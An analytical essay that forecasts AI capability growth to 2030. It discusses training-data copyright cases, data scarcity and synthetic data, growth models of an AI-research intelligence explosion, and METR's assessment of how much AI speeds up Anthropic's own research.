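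American courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on whether the use serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Lee (2025) argued in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training* that this ruling showed the industry how to train models legally, if higher courts upheld it. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for another developer, Meta. But according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), he warned that large amounts of AI-written work competing with the originals could defeat fair use in a better-argued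 case.

The first appeals court to rule went the other way. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of court decisions. A start-up called ROSS used the summaries to train a competing search tool, and on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because the tool couldn't write new text. But Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that the court took into account damage to a potential market for licensing training data, which both California judges had refused to do. If other courts follow the Third Circuit on this point, developers may have to pay for much more of their text. According to Legal 500, the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, which concern generative AI, are still pending.

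In July 2026, a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of claims over pirated books. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that it pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The total is only about two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. But if an average book has 100,000 tokens, the books contain just 48 billion tokens, and the price is 3 cents a token. At that rate, 102 trillion tokens of web text would cost over $3 trillion. A piracy settlement isn't a market price, and nobody would charge that much for ordinary web pages, but the calculation shows that developers can afford to license selected collections and could never pay book prices for the whole web.

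A worse legal outcome remains possible. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) says that damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, and some authors who rejected the settlement are still suing.

For the forecast, losing access to text has the same effect as having a smaller stock. If owners withdrew half of the usable text, including old copies, a run in the middle row of the repetition table would move to the bottom row and lose another 2 or 3 ECI points. The loss could be greater, because owners of the most actively maintained sites restrict them most, so the withdrawn text would probably be better than average. The 5% to 7% that owners had restricted across the three datasets by 2024 would make little difference.

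### Synthetic data and model collapse

Developers can't get some of the data they need most by collecting more web pages. The web contains many finished documents but few records of how people produced them. A company's published accounts, for example, don't show which figures the accountant doubted, whom she asked or what she corrected. Longpre and colleagues also found that much web text is a poor match for what people ask chatbots to do. Developers have to produce the missing data themselves or pay someone else to produce it.

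Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. Models can produce plenty of it. OpenAI's were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a new model may learn nothing new from training on such output, or may even get worse.

The extreme form of this problem is model collapse. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a developer trains each new model only on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of those documents mentions the disease is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns about the disease, and neither do its successors. Other rare facts vanish in the same way, until only the most common patterns are left. Researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto demonstrated the effect in *Nature*. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, reports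 that models lost rare cases and produced gibberish within a few generations.

The usual reply is that models trained on synthetic text lose rare information when developers discard the human text. If developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it, information about a rare disease, for example, stays in the training data. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic data reduced the problem. Developers have good reason to keep their old data, so a full collapse is unlikely. Diminishing returns are a more realistic worry, because some of the cited work found that models improved more slowly with scale when they trained on synthetic data.

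Synthetic data is most useful when something other than the model can check it. As in RL, training on the payroll repairs that pass their tests teaches the next model which repairs work. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. Without a reliable check, developers can ask another model to judge the output, but that model may make the same mistakes as the one that produced it. Epoch AI is uncertain how broad and lasting the gains from synthetic data will be.

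### Tasks written for reinforcement learning

An RL environment consists of a task, the files and tools needed to do it, and a program that scores the result. For an expense claim, it might contain a mailbox, receipts, bank records, and a list of everything a correct claim must include.

A small amount of human-written data can support a large amount of reasoning training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. By comparison, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying people to write enough ordinary text for pretraining would therefore be far too expensive, but developers can afford to pay experts to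 write problems for reasoning training.

There is little public data on what these tasks cost or how many experts can write them. 아시아경제 reports that Google, Microsoft and others spend enormous sums hiring experts to write problems, and quotes a Korea University professor who says the cost of producing and checking difficult data is rising exponentially. Exame cites industry reports that data makes up as much as 30% of the training cost of some advanced models. Neither article gives a price per task.

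To estimate roughly when the cost would matter, suppose that writing a task and its checker takes an expert as long as doing the task, at $120 an hour. A 16-hour task then costs about $1,900, and 100,000 of them cost $190 million, around 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. But RL needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, so developers have to replace tasks as models improve. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the tasks have to become eight times longer each year. After two years, each task takes 1,024 hours and costs $123,000, and 100,000 of them cost $12 billion. On these assumptions, the cost of tasks doubles each year relative to compute spending, even if compute spending quadruples every year.

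There are good reasons to expect the real cost to grow more slowly. A checker can take much less work to write than a solution, for example when the task is to make a program run ten times faster. Models can draft new tasks for experts to correct, and skills learned on tasks of a few days may carry over to tasks of a month. All three are most plausible in programming and mathematics. An expert who writes a month-long task in business strategy has to decide what a good result would look like, and may have to wait years to find out whether the strategy worked.

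### How much to subtract

The baseline of 15 ECI points a year already reflects past data problems, so a forecast should subtract only for problems that get worse.

The largest training runs should use up the stock of public text late in the decade. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the effective stock is enough for a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest run grows threefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that size in autumn 2029, or in 2030 if RL takes half the compute. If 20% of web text is usable, the total loss by the end of 2030 would be about 2 points.

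A shortage of good new tasks could slow progress more. Patel and Han's small-model experiments suggest that better data accounts for about two-thirds of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress contributes 6 to 8 of the 15 points a year, so 4 or 5 of them may depend on developers continuing to improve their data. If that contribution halved at the start of 2029, the ECI would be another 4 or 5 points lower by the end of 2030 than it would otherwise have been.

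| Case | Points lost by the end of 2030 | Delay at 10 to 12 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes make up for scarce text | 0 | None |
| Text runs short, but the supply of tasks keeps up | 2 | About 2 months |
| Only 10% of web text is usable and data improves half as fast | 8 to 10 | 8 to 12 months |

The middle case is the best default because developers have a strong incentive to solve the problem and several partial solutions that don't all depend on the same assumption. The bottom case, a loss of 8 points or more, also deserves some probability. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%. Progress has continued since, but that is only mild evidence against a shortage, because Villalobos and colleagues didn't expect one before 2026. A probability near 10% still seems reasonable for the bottom case, which is much milder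 than a halt.

Data limits could slow progress in some fields much more than they slow the ECI. Developers can replace scarce text with synthetic solutions and RL tasks mainly where programs can check the answers. Most benchmarks cover this kind of work because they also need automatic scoring, so the ECI could stay close to its trend while progress slowed in fields such as management or strategy. A forecaster can look for this by comparing how fast new models improve on automatically scored tasks and on work that experts have to grade. If performance on expert-graded work falls steadily further behind, data limits are probably slowing progress more than the ECI indicates.

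## Testing whether AI research feedback would make progress explosive

Slower compute growth and scarcer data would both slow the ECI's rise, but AI research feedback could accelerate it. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If each generation speeds up the development of the next one enough, the ECI's yearly gain will keep rising.

### A growth model of AI research

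Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with an invented example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and lasts 1.5 months. Each doubling is then shorter than the last, and efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months.

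Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty does.

Economists describe this with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a version of it for their compute slowdown, and its general form is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, meaning how much cognitive work it can do on a given amount of computing power. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 1, each doubling of A halves the rate of progress from a given effort.

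If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A also doubles R. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β),

so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The result turns on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is below 1, progress slows down, and if it is above 1, progress keeps speeding up. The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days, the fast end of Forethought's rough guess of one to two months. The last column uses the earlier estimate that ten times the effective compute adds 10 to 13 ECI points.

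| r | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling | Growth of A in the first year | ECI points in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long as the last | 69 days | 85-fold | 19 to 25 |
| 1 | The same time | 30 days | 4,600-fold | 37 to 48 |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times as long as the last | 13 days | Infinite after 160 days | No limit |

(Forethought fixes λ at 1 instead of β, so at r = 0.7 its doublings lengthen by 35%. The dividing line at r = 1 is the same.)

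Only the bottom row is explosive in the strict sense. Even the top row gains more than the current 15 points in the first year, with no new chips, but it adds only 8 to 10 points in the second. Even a fizzle would therefore be a very large event, and for the first few months it could look much like an explosion.

The equation itself is an assumption. Princeton's CITP points out that if intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, as might happen if designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess, growth is "barely more than linear". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers growth at a rate proportional to A × log A, which is faster than exponential, but A remains finite at every date. The same paper shows that A can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero. If every generation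 takes at least a month to build and test, this can't happen, however large each improvement is.

### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
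| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but these jobs and degrees are a poor measure of research on algorithms. Forethought considers the image-recognition estimate more relevant than those for the other specific fields, but it measures effort by counting researchers and ignores how good they are. It also concerns the compute needed to train a model, while the feedback loop depends partly on the compute needed to run one.

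Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out post-training and new capabilities. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the period and may explain some of the progress. That range is wide enough to include both progress that clearly slows down and progress that accelerates explosively.

Evidence from language models doesn't narrow the estimate of r much. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithms (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (R). In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists assume that both grow threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. With the same growth in effort, the estimate from small public models that algorithms improve 1.57-fold a year gives an r of 0.4, the sixfold estimate for leading models gives 1.6,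 and Epoch AI's tenfold guess gives 2.1.

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than these figures suggest. According to the blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but the model still allows one.

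### When AI does only part of the work

The calculation with r assumes that AI does all the research. Until it does, the work that people still do limits the speed-up. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI does eight weeks of the work ten times as fast. The project then takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other two weeks of work would limit the speed-up to fivefold.

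This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Sceptics like the law because it explains how AI can write most of a company's code without making the company much faster. But the limit on the speed-up rises steeply as the automated share of the work approaches 100%. It is 5 times at 80% and 100 times at 99%, so a large speed-up could still follow a long period of modest ones. The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If coding comes to take almost no time or money, researchers can choose projects that need more coding and less of everything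 else.

The date of near-complete automation therefore matters as much as r for a forecast to 2030. METR's *Notes* describes a simple model, published by Thomas Kwa in February 2026, that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. If that is right, even an r of 1.3 would have little effect on the ECI before 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit if people believe that automation will come sooner. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further and gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

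### Whether compute for experiments is a hard limit

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

The dispute is about how far thinking can replace experiments. If it can't at all, R stays fixed when compute is fixed, however many AI researchers there are. With β at 1, each doubling of A would then take twice as long as the one before, and the feedback loop would die out quickly. If thinking can easily replace experiments, compute hardly matters.

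Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, each on a model of some fixed ability. If efficiency doubles, the developer can run 200. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run, stop it once the answer is clear, and work more on areas like prompting and agent software, which need little compute. They could also test ideas on small models, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

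All this depends on how large an informative experiment has to be. If researchers can only trust a test that uses 1% of the compute in the largest training run, then better software doesn't reduce the compute each test needs, and the developer can still run only 100 a month. Gundlach and colleagues' work on methods that help only at large scale suggests that tests do need to be large, as does OpenAI's experience with ideas that looked good in small tests. Forethought also concedes that researchers used to get a new set of easy discoveries each time compute grew, and that this would stop if hardware were fixed.

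Nobody has settled this with data. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour and compute can replace each other from changes in wages and compute prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill attribute most of the disagreement among experts to the lack of strong evidence. An AI company could produce such evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

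Training time is a weaker objection, because it delays an explosion more than it prevents one. The largest runs take months, but a developer whose methods become 30 times as efficient can use part of the gain to shorten them. For example, the next run could take a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute.

Through 2030, a hard limit on experiments would be less severe than the fixed-hardware model implies, because hardware will keep growing. The limit would tie progress to the growth of research compute, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed. The projection of 10 to 12 ECI points a year after 2028 would then hold even if AI did all the thinking.

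### Lambert's three frictions

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects AI to become central to AI development without making progress explosive. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, he describes three frictions that would offset the gains.

**Research that AI can automate is too narrow.** Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but loss is a poor guide to how useful the model is. The best researchers combine many changes without letting one spoil another. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in doing post-training well is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also says that people were excited about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate model design, when he was a doctoral student, but that it never changed his job.

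An experiment from the summer of 2026, described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), supports him. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept following approaches that had plainly failed.

Even real gains from narrow research may run out. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but only reaches the low-hanging ones. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", where progress accelerates while AI improves one part of the process, then stalls on the parts AI can't improve.

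Forethought answers that narrowness affects when an explosion could start, not what would happen once AI can do every research task. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a more direct reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models have recently become so good at, because both reward working persistently through many accessible ideas. The comparison is plausible for tuning a training program but weaker for choosing what to work on, because a mathematician can check a proof at a desk, while an AI researcher may need a large training run to find out whether an idea works.

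Models could also improve at research without improving as much at other tasks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that models will probably need new methods to learn from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues similarly say that progress could accelerate in coding and mathematics but hardly at all in other fields, although they add that a narrow system might discover the missing learning method and so extend the gains to those fields.

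**Each additional agent helps less.** A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Lambert doubts that many people can direct 30 or 40, or think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who shares Lambert's scepticism, has since argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

The model already includes this friction, as a λ below 1, and the case for a large speed-up can survive a very low λ. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the widely read essay Situational Awareness, imagines 100,000 times as many researchers as a leading laboratory employs, but claims only that they might do a decade's work in a year. That tenfold speed-up needs a λ of just 0.2. If AI did all the research, people would also no longer have to think of the tasks. But a λ of 0.2 makes a lasting explosion hard,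 because β would have to be even lower. The claim is about a huge one-off jump, worth 50 to 65 ECI points if compute for experiments weren't a limit.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites lower estimates from interviews with AI researchers, who put the speed-up from automation at between 2 and 20 times. It also says that Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers a thousandfold gain in a single year possible. In the growth model, a gain of that size corresponds to an r between 0.7 and 1, so it wouldn't require an explosion in the strict sense.

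**People control the resources.** Executives decide which projects get compute, and Lambert doubts that they will give billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working alone. He considers this a small effect, and competition should make it smaller, since a company that saw its rivals speeding up would have a strong reason to give its agents more compute. Opposition from outside the companies may matter more. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests. Forethought suggests that society might keep progress roughly exponential by adding barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

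Lambert concludes that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but he doesn't name a scale. If he means a constant yearly gain on something like the ECI, he agrees with the steady forecast.

### How strong the loop was in mid-2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is, with people still in it. Better algorithms raise a model's capability, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three links exceeds 1:

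r × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

They set r at 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 ECI points. To close the loop, those 6.5 points then have to raise research effort by about as much, which takes roughly 15% more effort per point. (With 10 to 13 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the threshold is nearer 20%.)

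Almost nothing is known about the middle link, so they use a rough substitute. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher, and by its release Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

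This conclusion is uncertain in both directions. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a worker who finishes tasks four times as fast doesn't produce four times the research if experiments take as long as before. Correcting for either would put the gain further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points doesn't show recent changes. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The result depends just as much on the assumed r. If r is 2, the top of Forethought's range, the threshold falls to about 7.5%, and the loop would already have been strong enough.

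In a METR note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more confident that the loop is too weak, writing in September that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so he is interpreting similar evidence differently rather than adding a second measurement. In that model's terms, a loop that weak would mean 1.5% to 3% more research effort per ECI point. Over 16 points, that compounds to 1.3 to 1.6 times the effort, whereas Anthropic's staff reported four times the productivity. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the productivity gain that staff report turns into research.

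Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI should produce a smaller speed-up, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and that progress has shown no sign of accelerating. Compute and spending did have to grow exponentially to keep up the pace over the last decade, but that is as consistent with steady progress as with a slowdown. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

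### After METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more recent than Forethought's 2025 report, Lambert's essay, the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and Naam's September post. METR guesses that AI caused most of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace since October 2025. If that is right, Naam's claim that nothing has accelerated no longer holds, at least inside Anthropic.

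It doesn't follow that r is above 1. By Amdahl's law, AI that did half the research instantly would also double the pace, but only once. An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing as models improve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, which would favour further growth. thezvi, who takes the assessment as a sign that full automation could be less than a year away, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most to whether the speed-up would keep growing. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who think that Anthropic's even faster growth in compute spending explains its progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but the compute used for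 experiments and for running AI researchers still could.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but this only means they thought it was possible. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8%. Both figures should probably be somewhat higher now.

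The main forecast should keep the baseline at 15 ECI points a year, because the trend already includes any feedback that has reached released models. Strong feedback should be a separate scenario with its own probability, since averaging it into the slope would describe neither outcome well. If effective compute grew three times as fast, the ECI would rise by about 45 points a year. One such year would put the ECI about 30 points above the baseline, which is more than the worst cases for compute and data together would subtract by the end of 2030.

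## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

A forecaster who treats strong feedback as a separate scenario needs a way to tell whether it has begun. The most direct evidence so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR compared the pace of the whole company's progress with its earlier pace. Most other studies measure one part of the work, such as how much code a programmer produces.

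### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and that they held about 15 interviews with staff. They also saw data that outsiders almost never see. The list that thezvi quotes includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

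METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic had more at stake because it was about to sell shares to the public. Fast progress attracts investors but also worries governments, so it is hard to say which result would have helped the company. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes the result a little more convincing.

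### What doubled

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer statement of the result, that benchmark progress in the past year equaled the progress from October 2023 to October 2025. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that the new trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year. That implies an old trend of about 15 points a year, the same as the baseline for released models.

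The confidence interval covers only the noise within one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other choices. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. From a base of 15 points a year, that range runs from about 20 to 45 points a year. The top is as fast as the scenario in which effective compute grows three times as fast, and the bottom is barely distinguishable from the pace of the latest released models.

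METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. If that's right, better algorithms have to account for the extra points. Compute supplied 7 to 9 of the old 15 points a year. If it still supplies as much, algorithms, the part that research can affect, now supply 20 to 22 of the 29, about three times as many as before, while the total has about doubled.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Infobae reports, and stresses how uncertain this is. Nobody can observe Anthropic working without AI, so the figure is a judgement based on interviews, surveys and internal data. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. If the 80% is right, AI accounts for about 11 of the extra 14 points a year. Without those 11 points, Anthropic would still be gaining 18 points a year, so the recent growth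 in AI help has made its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

### What unreleased models add

The models that matter most to this estimate haven't been released. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, between August and September, and between September and October, respectively. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies a model) had earlier put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

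The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, but the extra models also help test whether the speed-up was only a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, and a company can get a one-time gain when it starts training a larger family of models. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and concluded that a jump alone can't explain the results of the unreleased models. But a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits the data quite well. Under that fit, Anthropic now gains about 24 points a year instead of 29.

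If a company always waits three months before releasing a model, its released models trail its internal ones by three months but improve at the same rate. At 29 points a year, that delay would hide about 7 points of capability. The trend in released models understates the pace of progress only while the delay is growing, for instance because safety tests take longer. Forecasters should therefore treat internal scores as an early sign of where released models are going, and raise their estimate of the pace only if the gap between internal and released scores keeps widening.

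Another of METR's estimates may be more useful for forecasting the best model from any company. Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own record could be the better guide. A speed-up of 1.4 times would mean 21 points a year, close to the 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both publicly available.

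### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that the public now has to trust its judgement more than people should have to.

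Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

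Outsiders have no good reason to assume a figure above METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, because that range already takes the hidden evidence into account. In thezvi's reading, METR implies that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. But METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed.

An earlier document, Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026, shows how much can depend on wording. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026). Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up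 of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the assessment, together with Anthropic's safety policy, as showing that the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

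Part of this dispute comes from using "twice" with two different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as relative to how fast the work would go without AI. METR's 1.9 is for Anthropic's progress in the past year relative to its progress before. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, progress could be 1.9 times as fast as it used to be but only 1.6 times as fast as it would be without the extra help from AI. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's "around twice" could then both be true.

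The published estimates have also risen over time. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, the Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7 and METR gave 1.9 in November. The rise mostly reflects better knowledge of the past year, not an accelerating process. The estimates describe much the same period with different data, and "at least 1.5" is compatible with 1.9.

### Well-specified tasks and ordinary work

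METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, such as repairing a payroll program so that it passes its tests, which leaves out tasks like deciding whether the company should replace the program. The AECI mostly measures well-specified tasks, so it could rise faster than models' ability to do other work.

METR names this as one reason its estimate could be too high. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or to the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

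Other evidence suggests that benchmark results overstate how much useful work models can do. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A fix can pass the tests and still be badly written or break something that the tests don't cover.

Naam makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. OpenAI's figures include a time horizon for real research work at 80% success. From June to October 2026, that horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and more slowly than in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Naam expects the gap to keep growing.

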